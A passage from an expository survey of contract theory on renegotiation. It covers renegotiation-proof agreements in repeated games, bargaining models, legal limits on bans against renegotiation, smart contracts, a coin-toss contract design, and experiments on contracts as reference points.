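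In a simple example, two firms produce the same good at no cost and sell it at a price equal to 2 minus the total quantity. Together they can earn at most 1 per period, and they agree that one firm will take 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the small firm cheats, the large one can punish it by flooding the market while the small firm sells nothing. To keep the small firm from earning 0.1 by breaking the punishment, the large firm has to sell about 1.37 units. This lowers the price to about 0.63 and leaves the large firm with only 0.86, so it would rather forgive the offence and go back to earning 0.9.

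The small firm can foresee this, so the agreement fails. Farrell and Maskin calculate that each firm needs more than a ninth of the joint profit, whereas without renegotiation two patient firms could sustain any division that gave both something. If the firms compete by setting prices, each needs nearly a third. A cheating firm can then slightly undercut any fixed price the victim charges and take its customers, so the victim has to vary its price unpredictably to punish the cheater, which is expensive.

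Punishment can also be impossible. In Farrell and Maskin's variant of stone-paper-scissors, the winner of a round gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they match. The players could earn one half each by taking turns to win. But however the victim plays, an offender who responds well can earn at least as much as she does, so she cannot punish him and earn more than he does. Only the ordinary result of one third each survives renegotiation. Such games are rare. Evans and Maskin (1989) prove in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that for almost any choice of payoffs, two sufficiently patient players have an efficient agreement that passes the weak test.

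### What a group may compare its agreement with

Some agreements that look easy to improve also pass the weak test. If the traders defect every month whatever happens, their agreement allows only one future, so it contains no alternative that both would prefer. Yet they would surely switch to the penance agreement if they thought of it.

Under Farrell and Maskin's stronger test, an agreement is strongly renegotiation-proof if no other weakly renegotiation-proof agreement is better for everyone than any of its futures. The penance agreement passes and constant defection fails, but for patient firms that compete on price, no agreement passes. Farrell and Maskin accept that the test may be too strict, because it can reject an agreement by comparison with another that isn't credible either. Bernheim and Ray avoid the problem of no agreement passing by accepting a set of outcomes if it beats every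 set that beats it, either directly or through a chain of comparisons.

*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* (Pearce 1987) allows more punishments that hurt everyone. Suppose that after a breach both traders defect for one month and then resume cooperation. With a discount factor of one half, each trader's future payoffs are worth 2 when the punishment starts. A cheater gets 3 plus half of 2, which is 4, so he gains nothing by cheating. Farrell and Maskin would reject this agreement because both traders would prefer to skip the month of defection. On Pearce's account, a proposal to skip it and restart the same agreement is not credible, because the traders would skip the next punishment for the same reason and the agreement would no longer deter cheating.

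*Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1993) assumes that the parties have equal bargaining power. A party can object to a future that gives him little if some other self-enforcing agreement never leaves anyone with so little, whatever has happened. The offender can therefore object to the penance, because it leaves him with 1, while punishing with one month of mutual defection would never leave anyone with less than 2. Nobody can object to 2 on these grounds, because if a cheater could always count on more than 2 next month, each trader would need a future worth more than 4 to keep cooperating, and they cannot both have that.

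| Punishment for a breach | Offender's future | Victim's future | Farrell and Maskin's weak test | Abreu and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect for ever | 0 | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| Both defect for one month | 2 | 2 | Fails | Passes |
| Offender does penance for one month | 1 | 5 | Passes | Fails |

The two tests therefore disagree about both milder punishments. Farrell and Maskin ask whether the parties would both prefer something else, so a punishment survives if the victim benefits from it. Abreu and colleagues ask whether the person who suffers most has a fair complaint, and under modest assumptions their test treats offender and victim alike.

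In other definitions, the original agreement keeps some force as a social norm. Farrell and Maskin describe a version by Geir Asheim in which either party can insist at any time on returning to the norm. The offender may then fear accepting forgiveness. If he agrees to cooperate again, the victim can cheat him and insist on returning to the norm, which does not punish her because neither of them was following it when she cheated.

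No definition of a renegotiation-proof agreement has prevailed, because a game's payoffs do not determine what players would believe if someone proposed a fresh start. They might trust the new agreement, or they might expect to abandon it as easily as the last one. Pearce (1991), in *Repeated Games*, surveyed the competing definitions, and Pearce and Stacchetti (2023), in *Relational Contracts*, still list which punishments can withstand renegotiation among the open questions. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their own tests suit agreements among three or more parties, since some parties could renegotiate without the rest.

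### Putting the bargaining into the game

These definitions rule out agreements that the parties would abandon, but they don't describe the talks in which that would happen. Miller and Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, model those talks. At the start of each period, the parties bargain over how to behave from then on, and they can pay each other. If they fail to agree, no money changes hands and they behave as their last agreement specified for a disagreement.

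Once the traders can pay each other, they no longer carry out the penance. In the month of penance, the victim earns 3 and the offender loses 1, for a total of 2, while cooperation would earn them 4 together. The offender can therefore pay the victim to skip the penance. With equal bargaining power, they split the gain of 2 equally, so he pays her 2 and they cooperate at once. This raises the value of his future from 1 to 2 and hers from 5 to 6.

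The traders never carry out the penance, but it determines how much the offender must give up to be forgiven. He gives up less than he would lose by doing the penance, so deterrence is weaker. With a discount factor of one half, an offender who cheats gains 1 today and loses 2 next month, which is only just enough to deter him. By Miller and Watson's formulas, full cooperation in this example requires a discount factor of at least one half instead of one third.

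In some cases no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose that a trader who cooperates while the other defects loses 4 instead of 1. A month of penance would then leave the two of them with a combined loss of 1, and they would gain 5 by settling. The offender can always get 0 in a month by refusing the penance, and an equal split of the gain from settling adds 2.5. He would therefore do better after cheating than when he cooperated, which earned him 2 a month. In an early draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, Miller and Watson find that patient players with equal bargaining power can sustain cooperation only if the cheater's gain is larger than his victim's loss, both measured against mutual defection.

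Miller and Watson's theory relies on an assumption they call no-fault disagreement. What the parties do after talks fail may depend on who cheated in the past, but not on who made the rejected offer or what it was. Otherwise the parties could punish anyone who proposed an improvement and reward anyone who refused one, and a wasteful arrangement could survive every offer to replace it. Safronov and Strulovici, in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, also include the proposals in the game but let the parties punish the proposer. Miller and Watson (2023), in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, report that both efficient and wasteful outcomes typically survive under that more permissive approach. Under their own assumptions, every surviving equilibrium gives the parties the same total payoff.

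### Why a strong principal may get less work

Miller and Watson's later paper applies the theory to a principal who can see an agent's effort but has no court to enforce promises about it. An effort of e costs the agent e² and is worth e + e² to the principal, so together they gain e. With a discount factor of 0.8, the agent would be willing to make an effort of 4 if he could expect to receive all the future gains.

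In fact he can expect only what he can bargain for. If he has worked, the fallback is that he does nothing for the next period. Avoiding this is worth e to the two of them together, and he gets a share of e equal to his bargaining power. If he has shirked, the fallback is that he works without extra reward. They have nothing to gain by changing that, so he gets nothing. The highest effort he will make is therefore 4 times his share of the bargaining power.

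| Agent's share of bargaining power | Effort | Agent's payoff per period | Principal's payoff per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 0 |

These are the payoffs after a period in which the agent has worked. A principal with all the bargaining power gets no effort, because everyone knows she will concede nothing once the work is done. This is the hold-up problem again, applied to a promised bonus. In the standard models that Miller and Watson criticise, by contrast, the right to make take-it-or-leave-it offers has no effect on which outcomes are possible.

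The fallback must also depend on whether the agent worked or shirked. If a failure to agree always meant a period apart, his bargaining position would be the same either way, so he would never work.

Miller and Watson argue that their approach is more realistic than renegotiation-proofness, which leaves no room for disagreement. They point out that parties who cannot agree often waste money, as in strikes and lockouts. But in their model the parties always reach agreement, so the fallback for failed talks, which the theory depends on, never occurs. Testing the theory on a real relationship would require finding out what the parties believed would happen if talks broke down.

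### Contracts written to be renegotiated away

A written contract can provide that fallback. In Kostadinov's employment model, described earlier, the parties sign very uneven pay terms for the next period and replace them if both have behaved well.

Keeping the uneven terms as a punishment for misbehavior would fail for the same reason as permanent defection, since both parties would prefer a balanced contract. In Kostadinov's model, the uneven terms still serve as a punishment because they determine how good an offer the agent can hold out for.

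Suppose, as in the hidden-effort example, that the agent's utility is the logarithm of his pay. Output is equally likely to be high or low, and next period's terms pay him 4 if it is high and 0.04 if it is low. These terms are worth as much to him as a sure wage of 0.40, leaving aside the cost of effort. If he has shirked, he expects no bonus on top of them, so he will accept an offer worth as little as 0.40. If the principal has broken a promise, they both expect her to add a bonus of 0.96 after low output. The terms are then worth a sure wage of 2 to him, so she has to offer at least that to replace them.

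Nobody can make the principal pay the bonus, and an impatient principal would pay only a small one. More extreme contract terms make a small bonus enough. If the contract pays 40 after high output and 0.004 after low, it is again worth a sure wage of 0.40 without a bonus, but a bonus of only 0.10 raises its value to about 2. This is why patience does not matter in Kostadinov's result, as long as the contract can specify high enough salaries. He also proves that very impatient parties cannot reach the first best with one-period contracts, or with long-term contracts that they never rewrite.

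The method needs only two sets of terms, one for the current period and one for later. *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement* (Miller, Olsen and Watson, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion in a model based on Miller and Watson's theory of bargaining. In a wide range of settings, the parties negotiate the same contract every period, and its terms are the same for every period after the first.

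If the principal can close the firm, she will pay no more to replace extreme terms than closure would cost her. In that case, the effort the parties can sustain again depends on their patience, as it does with one-period contracts.

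## Whether the parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate

Many of the losses described so far would disappear if two parties could make a binding promise not to change their contract. In *Beatty v Guggenheim Exploration Co* (1919), Justice Cardozo wrote that a clause forbidding change may itself be changed. The dispute concerned a mining venture on Bonanza Creek in the Yukon, according to the New York Court of Appeals' earlier ruling in the same case, *Beatty v Guggenheim Exploration* (1918). The company had agreed orally to let an employee invest, but later relied on a clause in his contract requiring amendments to be in writing. Cardozo held that the clause did not cancel the company's consent, because "no limitation self-imposed can destroy their power to contract again".

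That clause controlled only the form of a change. Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, searched for English and American cases about a complete ban on changes to a two-party contract and found none. Lawyers infer that a court would refuse to enforce such a ban. They base this on cases like Beatty and on the *Restatement*, under which parties cannot sign away their power to vary their duties.

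Some courts enforce clauses that require changes to a contract to be in writing. The Uniform Commercial Code allows them for sales of goods, and the UK Supreme Court upheld one in *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018), a dispute over a licence to occupy an office. But such a clause would not stop a principal from making a new offer in writing.

### What an enforceable ban would do

A ban on renegotiation can work even though both parties want the change when they make it, because one of them often regrets the change later and then has a reason to ask a court to enforce the ban.

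In the hidden-effort example, the agent's contract pays him 1.82 after a good result and 0.67 after a bad one. Suppose he has worked hard and the principal replaces these wages with a sure 1.49. After a good result he would prefer the original 1.82, and after a bad one she would prefer to pay only 0.67. If a court would enforce a ban on renegotiation, one of them would therefore always have a reason to sue for the original terms, and neither could rely on the sure wage. The agent would still bear the risk and have a reason to work. A ban would not preserve the teacher's test, because no pupil would want to enforce it.

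Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argues that the law should make it easier for parties to commit not to renegotiate. She points out that both parties may gain from being bound to the original terms, even if both will later want to change them, whereas lawyers usually think of a contract as binding each party to the other. According to Davis, she expects the problem to arise wherever an agent dislikes risk and the results of his work arrive late, as in sharecropping and managers' pay.

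A ban on renegotiation could also discourage deceptively low bids. Davis describes a software developer who offers to build a retailer's website for less than it will cost him, planning to demand more when she no longer has time to replace him. If the price could not change, he would gain nothing by bidding low.

### The case against enforcing a ban

Davis accepts that the parties could gain in these ways but sees no compelling reason to enforce bans, mainly because few parties seem to want one, and those who do can already get the same effect by setting up a trust, described below. Demand may be low because a ban also blocks useful changes. Suppose the developer's pay depends on how many people visit the website, and a deep recession keeps shoppers away. Both sides might then prefer a fixed fee, but when they signed, they would have found it hard to define how deep a recession should trigger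 the change.

A complete ban on renegotiation can easily do more harm than good. In the hidden-effort example, the chance to renegotiate leaves the principal 0.44 worse off. If an unforeseen event could make a rewritten contract worth 3 more to her than the old one, a ban would benefit her only if the probability of that event was below about 15 per cent.

Asking for or accepting a ban on renegotiation can also weaken a party's bargaining position. A customer who asks for one may reveal that she has few other suppliers. If the developer readily accepts, he may reveal that he does not mind risk, and the customer can then offer him less for bearing it. The parties may also be able to evade a ban by disguising the extra pay as a separate deal.

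A ban on renegotiation can harm outsiders too. Suppose a customer has agreed to buy from a supplier at 50, or pay damages of 25 if she switches. The supplier's cost is 40, and a new competitor could do the job for 30. The competitor would have to charge 25 or less to win the customer, so it stays out. If the parties can renegotiate, the supplier can cut the damages to 15. He then gets more than his lost profit of 10, and the competitor can charge up to 35. A ban would prevent this cut and keep the competitor out.

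Schmitz's point that renegotiation limits how far a principal can distort a contract to reduce the agent's rent also counts against enforcing every ban.

Davis bases his view that few parties want to ban renegotiation partly on how lawyers draft contracts. Lawyers often include clauses against oral changes even though courts often disregard them, so he would expect some to try a complete ban if their clients wanted one. This is weak evidence, because a clause against oral changes can prevent misunderstandings between honest parties even if no court will enforce it. But an unenforceable ban on renegotiation is useless, since it matters only when both parties want to break it.

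### Penalties owed to outsiders

Parties who cannot forbid a change can try to make it expensive. Suppose the principal promises to pay a third party 1 if she ever changes the agent's contract. The sure wage would save her only 0.10, so she will not pay 1 to offer it. But she can offer the third party 0.05 to give up its claim, and it will accept because it gets nothing if the contract stays as it is. Thomas Schelling, whom Davis cites, suggested that a third party who held such claims for a living might refuse the offer to protect its reputation.

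Adding more third parties makes their consent harder to buy, but negotiating with all of them at the start is expensive. Davis proposes a trust that avoids this cost and uses a website example to show how it would work.

1. The developer and the retailer settle their terms as if they could never change them.
2. They add a clause that requires the developer to pay a trustee everything he gains from any later change.
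3. The trustee acts for a large group, such as all the members of the local Better Business Bureau. The terms of the trust forbid the trustee to waive the payment and the members to transfer their interests.
4. The retailer receives a share of whatever the trustee collects, which gives her a reason to report a change.

If the developer then raises his price from $100,000 to $150,000, the trustee can sue him for the extra $50,000. The retailer can wait until she has her website before she alerts the trustee. The developer therefore gains nothing by demanding more, and he could avoid the payment only if every member consented.

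Davis found no sign that anyone used this method, although common financial contracts contain its main elements. He concludes that few parties want contracts they cannot change. Another possible explanation is that lawyers doubt courts would enforce the method. Davis answers the objections that a judge might treat the trust as a sham or the payment as an unlawful penalty.

Other agreements already let outsiders limit renegotiation. The National Basketball Association's 1999 agreement with its players barred teams from renegotiating a player's contract between 1 March and 30 June, and from reducing his salary at any time. Davis thinks most of the league's restrictions protect its salary caps, but he finds the ban near the end of the season hard to explain except as a way to preserve incentives.

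A seller with many customers can also use a most favoured nation clause to promise that none will pay more than any other. Suppose the seller in the rental example has many buyers, half of whom value each period's use of the machine at 30 and half at 10. After the first period, she would like to rent the machine to the low types at 10 for the second period, but the clause would require her to give the high types the same price. She would gain 10 from each low type and lose 20 on each high type, so she keeps the price at 30. The high types therefore have no reason to wait, and she earns as much as under full commitment.

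The clause permits a price cut only if fewer than a third of the buyers are high types, and in that case the seller would have charged 10 from the start. But as Davis points out, the clause also restricts the terms she can offer new customers, and it does not prevent a change she is willing to give everyone.

### Managers who are hard to buy out

A firm may sign a contract with an outsider to influence a competitor. For example, its owners could threaten a price war by handing control of prices to a manager who cares more about beating competitors than about profit. Davis notes that this does little good if the owners can change the manager's contract once a competitor has entered, because the competitor expects them to do so and enters anyway.

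Dewatripont argued in 1988 that such contracts can keep some of their effect if one party to them has private information. Suppose calling off the war would save the owners 10. Winning it would advance the manager's career, and that advancement is equally likely to be worth 4 or 9 to him. Only he knows which. Offering him 9 to stop would always work but would leave the owners only 1. Offering him 4 would work half the time and leave them 6 when it did, or 3 on average. They therefore offer 4, and a competitor that enters faces a war half the time.

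The threat depends on the owners having only one chance to make an offer. If they could quickly make another, they would soon offer 9 to a manager who had refused 4, so even a manager who valued victory at only 4 would hold out for 9. The competitor also has to know about the contract and believe that the owners have not secretly replaced it.

### Giving up the chance to adjust or to learn

The insured firm described earlier could keep its full-commitment contract if it had to choose one workforce for both periods, because the insurer could not then offer to lift the second period's restriction. But a firm whose business really changes could not adjust its workforce.

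The parties can also limit what the principal learns. Dewatripont and Maskin find that an owner may gain by restricting her own monitoring, and the rental example offers a simple parallel. The seller wants to cut the second-period price because she has seen the buyer refuse to pay 30 in the first. Suppose instead that an automatic lock lets him use the machine for 30 a period, and she can't find out whether he has used it until both periods are over. She still thinks he is equally likely to be either type. A price of 30 would bring in 15 on average and a price of 10 would bring in 10, so she leaves it at 30.

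But the low type wants her to know that he has not used the machine, because she would then rent it to him for 10. If he can show her the lock's records, she will find out, so the contract must prevent him from proving it as well as prevent her from looking. This method also doesn't suit problems where the agent's effort is hidden, because the principal then gains by seeing more, as in Hermalin and Katz's model.

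Lenders face a similar temptation to lend more to a borrower who should never have had the first loan. In the earlier lending example, a lender who has advanced one dollar to a bad project gains $0.50 by advancing a second. Suppose two banks share the loan, and each must spend $0.30 to check the project and agree to new terms. Their combined cost of $0.60 exceeds the $0.50 gain, so they refuse to continue. Entrepreneurs with bad projects expect this and do not apply. Entrepreneurs with good projects lose nothing, because they can repay without a new agreement.

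A single bank could undo this by buying both shares of the loan and paying for only one check. Divided lending also hurts a sound business that runs into temporary trouble, because its banks may refuse more credit even if it would be worthwhile.

Bondholders are usually far more numerous than banks. In the United States, the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 requires the unanimous consent of a corporation's bondholders for certain changes, but a bankruptcy court can usually impose those changes. No such court exists for governments, which have often issued bonds with clauses that also require unanimous consent. Davis reports that some scholars see these clauses as a way to stop a government from falsely claiming it cannot pay. Others think lawyers included them by accident and kept copying them.

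### Contracts that run on a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and that nobody can alter without enormous computing power. Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, argue that a smart contract on a blockchain can impose damages that the parties cannot renegotiate and a court cannot reverse. At the time, Malani was advising a company that used blockchains, and both had consulted for a start-up in the field.

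Their proposal could help with the procedures that Maskin and Moore designed to protect investment. In the redesign example, a buyer who challenges the seller's claim must pay 12 to a third party, who may secretly share it with her. A program could instead send the 12 to an account that nobody can open. That would leave no third party to collude with, and no later agreement could recover the money.

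Holden and Malani concede that a government could ban such programs. They also accept that the procedures still require the parties to agree on the facts, but they think an open record may help.

A program that nobody can stop is less useful for incentive pay, because the parties can sign another contract alongside it. Suppose the program pays the agent 1.82 after a good result and 0.67 after a bad one. Once he has worked hard, the principal can offer him ordinary insurance, under which he pays her 0.33 after a good result and she pays him 0.82 after a bad one. The program still runs as written, but the agent no longer bears any risk because he ends up with 1.49 either way.

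An unstoppable program would also keep running after someone found a mistake in it, which is one reason for the off switches mentioned earlier. Attar and colleagues point to widely used software that lets the operators of a smart contract pause or replace it. These controls make renegotiation possible again.

### A coin toss that deters new offers

Attar and colleagues leave the parties free to renegotiate but make renegotiating unprofitable for the principal. They start from Fudenberg and Tirole's model, in which it is never certain that the agent will work hard if the principal can make a new offer afterwards. Their contract changes this by giving the agent a hidden option. With the numbers from the hidden-effort example, it works as follows.

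1. The contract normally pays the agent 1.82 after a good result and 0.67 after a bad one.
2. If the principal makes a new offer, he can privately tell the contract to toss a fair coin before he replies. Only he sees how it lands.
3. If he wins, his wages under the old contract rise to 3.00 or 1.11, which adds 0.5 to his utility. If he loses, they fall to 1.11 or 0.41, which takes away 0.5.
4. He then accepts or refuses the offer. If he accepts, it replaces the old contract and the toss no longer matters. If he refuses, the old contract pays the wages that the toss has set, and the contract makes his message and the result of the toss public so that a court can check them.

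If the agent has worked hard and the principal offers him a sure wage of 1.49, he would accept if there were no coin toss, and she would save 0.10. When the toss is available, he does better to toss the coin before deciding. He takes the 1.49 if he loses, but if he wins he keeps the improved old contract, which costs her 2.62 on average. Her expected wage bill is therefore 2.06, compared with 1.59 had she made no offer.

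No other sure wage does better for her.

| Principal's offer | Agent's response | Her expected wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | Does not toss the coin | 1.59 |
| Sure wage of 0.90 or less | Refuses | 1.59 |
| Sure wage just above 0.90 | Accepts only if he loses the toss | 1.76 |
| Sure wage of 1.49 | Accepts only if he loses the toss | 2.06 |
| Sure wage of 2.46 | Accepts even if he wins the toss | 2.46 |

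A risky offer would cost the principal more than a sure wage that the agent valued equally, so she makes no offer. The agent expects the original terms to stay in force and works hard every time. The toss never takes place, and the principal earns 2.41, as she would under full commitment.

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the principal makes no new offer only if she is unsure whether the agent has worked hard, so he must sometimes shirk. Here she would be unsure how the coin had landed, and that uncertainty costs nothing because it arises only if she makes an offer. Even if she believed he had shirked, an offer would raise her expected wage bill from 1.13 to at least 1.24.

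The stakes of the toss must be high enough to deter the principal from renegotiating. If the toss changed the agent's utility by only 0.1, the principal could make an offer that he would accept after losing, and her expected wage bill would fall to 1.55. In this example, the change has to be at least 0.22 to deter a principal who is certain that the agent has worked hard, and about 0.29 to deter one who is certain that he has not.

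As described, the contract leaves the agent indifferent in two ways. He does equally well whether or not he works hard, and he expects to do no worse by tossing the coin without an offer, although this would raise the principal's expected wage bill to 1.79. Attar and colleagues remove both problems by slightly increasing the reward for hard work and making the losing terms slightly worse. The agent then strictly prefers to work hard, and he strictly prefers not to toss the coin unless he receives an offer.

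### What the coin toss requires

The agent must see the result of the toss before he replies to the offer. If he saw it only afterwards, the toss would be worth nothing to him on average, and he would accept a sure wage of 1.50. An ordinary contract with random wages therefore does not help.

The principal must not be able to make her offer depend on the toss. If everyone could see the toss, she could offer a sure wage of 1.50 that applied only if the coin landed on the agent's winning side. He would then do better to keep his normal wages and take the 1.50 half the time, and her expected wage bill would fall to 1.55. Attar and colleagues solve this by letting the agent secretly choose which side wins, so that the toss itself can be public.

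They suggest that he keep his choice secret by publishing a scrambled version of his message on a blockchain. Nobody can read it, but once he reveals the original message and the random code he combined with it, anyone can check that they match the scrambled version. If he accepts a new offer, he never has to reveal them.

This hides the message from the principal but does not stop the agent from showing it to her. She could offer him a sure wage of 1.50 if he proved he had not used the coin. He would then leave the coin alone, show her the proof and take the wage. Attar and colleagues' result assumes that no new offer can depend on the message in this way. A practical version would therefore need a message that the agent could not prove he had sent, for the same reason that the low-value buyer must not be able to show the seller the lock's records.

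Their sample program has another gap, because it tosses the coin only after the principal has reported the result of the agent's work. In the model, he must see the toss when he replies to an earlier offer. They describe the program as a minimal demonstration that is not ready for use.

The new offer must also replace the old contract completely. If the principal can add a side contract, as in the blockchain example, she can offer insurance that applies only if the old contract pays its normal wages of 1.82 or 0.67. The agent would lose this insurance by using the coin, so he accepts the offer and does not use it. Attar and colleagues respond with a different contract, under which the toss affects his pay only after a good result. After a bad result, his wage is always the same, so the principal cannot tell from it whether he used the coin. They report that this restores the full-commitment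 outcome if the agent's relative risk aversion is constant, but the paper does not include the proof.

Some of the other requirements are less strict. The principal gains nothing by demanding an immediate answer, because she cannot stop the agent from using the coin first. Courts do not need to check when he sent his message, since he does best to wait for an offer. If his pay cannot fall below zero, the contract can replace the fair coin with a lottery that gives him a small chance of a large gain. Attar and colleagues also adapt the contract to unlimited rounds of renegotiation. In that version, the agent receives a sure wage after the toss whether he wins or loses, so the parties have no risk left to remove.

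All these versions rely on the rule that the old contract stays in force until both parties agree to replace it. If the principal could cancel it alone, as the seller can in Brzustowski and colleagues' model, the agent could not fall back on his improved terms after winning the toss.

The coin toss can also prevent useful changes. Suppose an unforeseen event makes a new contract worth 1 more to the principal, apart from wages. Her best offer is still one that the agent accepts only if he loses the toss, so the change happens half the time. She would pay enough to guarantee his consent only if the change were worth more than about 1.4 to her. If it were worth less than about 0.35, she would not make an offer.

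Attar and colleagues prove their result for hidden effort. They see no reason why the method should fail when the agent has private information from the start, but they have not worked out that case. Whether a similar contract could help the insurer or the seller of the rental machine is therefore still an open question.

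## What experiments show about second offers

The principal and agent in the coin-toss contract, like nearly everyone in the models so far, care only about their own payoffs and accept any offer that leaves them better off. Real people sometimes refuse a profitable offer because they think it is unfair, or accept it and then do poor work. Economists have run experiments to measure how often this happens and to test whether signing a contract changes what people consider fair.

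### What each side feels entitled to

Hart and Moore (2008) proposed the theory behind many of these experiments in *Contracts as Reference Points*. They distinguish between the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, and its spirit, which it cannot. If a caterer agrees to supply a wedding, for example, a judge can tell whether she provided food but not whether the cake was good. She is happy to do good work if she feels she has received what she is entitled to, but skimps on the cake if she feels short-changed, which Hart and Moore call shading. A customer can shade too, perhaps by paying slowly.

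In their theory, each side feels entitled to the best outcome that the contract allows. If the contract fixes a price of 60, neither side hopes for a different one. If it allows any price from 50 to 70, the caterer hopes for 70 and the customer for 50, so their disappointments add up to 20 whatever price they choose. If each side's shading costs the other 30 per cent of the shading side's disappointment, they lose 6 in total. A fixed price avoids this loss but may prevent them from trading if costs change.

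Renegotiation can bring the disappointment back. Suppose the price is fixed at 60, the wedding is worth 100 to the customer, and it costs the caterer 40. He then asks for a different menu, which is worth 25 more to him and costs her 5 more. The change would create a gain of 20, but the loss from shading depends on what they argue about:

- If they argue only about how to divide the 20, they lose 6 and are still 14 better off.
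- If any change reopens the whole price, they argue about the full 80 that the wedding is now worth to them together. They would lose 24, so they keep the old menu.

Hart and Moore think that both versions may be too optimistic. If a seller knows that the price can rise when her costs rise, she may feel entitled to a higher price even when they have not. Hart and Moore therefore prefer to assume that the parties must put any price flexibility into the original contract.

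Market prices can also cause resentment. If every other caterer now charges 90, a caterer with a contract at 60 may feel short-changed even though her contract never allowed more. Hart and Moore therefore suggest that people may do better to wait before signing if the market price is likely to move a lot. A couple might book a caterer six months before the wedding rather than five years.

### Loss aversion

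Herweg and Schmidt (2015), in *Loss Aversion and Inefficient Renegotiation*, explain failed renegotiation without relying on shading. In their theory, the parties judge new terms against the original contract and are loss averse, meaning they dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size.

Suppose an improved product is worth 50 more to a buyer and costs the seller 30 more. If the buyer feels a price rise twice as strongly as an equal improvement, he will pay at most 25 extra. The seller needs at least 30, so the two keep the old product and miss a combined gain of 20. Without an earlier contract for comparison, the higher price would not have felt like a loss. Herweg and Schmidt argue that this helps explain why people sometimes avoid long-term contracts that would otherwise benefit them.

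In both theories, the original contract can prevent a useful change even if neither side has private information and bargaining is free. Most models in earlier sections rule this out.

### Fixed prices and flexible prices

*Contracts as Reference Points* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) reports a test of the theory of entitlement on 328 students in Zurich. In each of 15 rounds, a buyer chose between a rigid contract with one price and a flexible contract that let him set the price later, up to 140. Two sellers then competed in an auction that set either the rigid contract's price or the bottom of the flexible contract's price range. The lowest possible price was 35.

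After signing, both sides learned the seller's cost, which was 20 with 80 per cent probability and 80 otherwise. The fixed price in a rigid contract was always too low to cover the higher cost, so when the cost was 80 there was no trade and each side received 10. If they traded, the seller chose between normal and poor quality. Poor quality reduced the product's value to the buyer from 140 to 100 and cost the seller 5 extra, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

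The actual results were very different from what would have happened if everyone had cared only about money. In that case, buyers would always have chosen the flexible contract, because their average profit would have been 93 with it and 86 with the rigid one. Both contracts would have given them the product for 35 when the cost was low. When the cost was high, they would have bought at 95 and gained 45 with the flexible contract, but gained only 10 with the rigid one.

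| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price at low cost | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Poor quality at low cost | 6% | 25% |
| Poor quality at high cost | No trade | 30% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers shaded more under the flexible contract even though they earned more from it. A simple dislike of unequal payoffs cannot explain this, because the rigid contract divided the gains less equally. Buyers chose the rigid contract half the time overall, rising from 38 per cent in the first round to 56 per cent in the last. About half the buyers said afterwards that they had chosen flexible contracts to avoid the risk of getting only 10.

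The clearest evidence for the theory comes from a version of the experiment in which the highest possible price was 95. This was also the lowest price the buyer could pay when the cost was high, so sellers could not hope for more. The rate of poor quality when the cost was high fell from 30 per cent to 5 per cent. Sellers had resented an average price of 98 when the buyer could have paid 140, but most accepted 95 when he could not have paid more.

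In the main version, 27 of the 68 sellers never provided poor quality, and 24 did so only under flexible contracts. The other 17 did so at least once under a rigid contract, which the theory cannot explain. The extra cost of shading was only 5, or a third of a Swiss franc. The experiment is good evidence against pure self-interest, but it cannot show how many people would pay a large sum to punish a trading partner.

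Erlei and Reinhold raised another objection, which Bartling and Schmidt describe in a paper discussed below. A buyer who wants to pay generously has to choose a flexible contract, so sellers may take that choice as a sign of fairness and a rigid contract as a sign of meanness. Erlei and Reinhold found support for this in a version where buyers did not choose the contract. Sellers may therefore have been reacting to what the choice suggested about the buyer as well as to the terms.

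### When the buyer can change the contract

Participants could not change their contracts in the original experiment. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder allowed changes in a follow-up, *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* Their analysis covers 692 students, including those from the original experiment.

In one treatment, the buyer could replace the contract after both sides had learned the cost. Because the seller could not veto the change, lawyers would call it repudiation rather than renegotiation in the usual sense. She could still respond by providing poor quality. Fehr and colleagues gave the buyer this much freedom to make the test hard for the theory. If he could change the contract at will, sellers might stop treating its terms as a guide to what they deserved.

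Sellers continued to accept the fixed price when the cost was low, even though buyers could have raised it at any time. Sellers with rigid contracts provided poor quality only 6 per cent of the time, the same rate as when the price could not be changed. This is evidence against Hart and Moore's concern that a price rise in hard times would make sellers feel entitled to one in good times.

When the cost was high, buyers with rigid contracts raised the price 80 per cent of the time. Sellers then provided poor quality in 15 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent under flexible contracts. Rigid contracts therefore allowed most of the useful trades without the resentment that flexible contracts caused when the cost was low. Buyers earned 85.4 on average with rigid contracts and 80.8 with flexible ones.

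This result challenges Dewatripont and Maskin's argument that the parties can always write any useful later change into the original contract. If people care only about money, writing the change in advance works as well as renegotiating later. In the experiment, buyers did better by promising one price and raising it only when necessary, because sellers who saw a higher price in the contract hoped to receive it even when their costs were low.

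Buyers could also use their power to cut the price. When the cost was low, they did this in only 4 per cent of rigid contracts and 6 per cent of flexible ones. More than half of the sellers whose price was cut responded with poor quality. A price cut raised the chance of poor quality by about 48 percentage points, which would cost the buyer about 19 on average, so a cut would pay only if it saved him more than that.

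Few buyers could have saved much by cutting the fixed price. Competition had brought the average down to 38.4, and no price could go below 35, so a typical cut was worth less than a quarter of a franc. Fehr and colleagues acknowledge that the temptation was low. Their results therefore do not show that resentment would deter a company that could save millions by breaking its word.

### When the parties can talk

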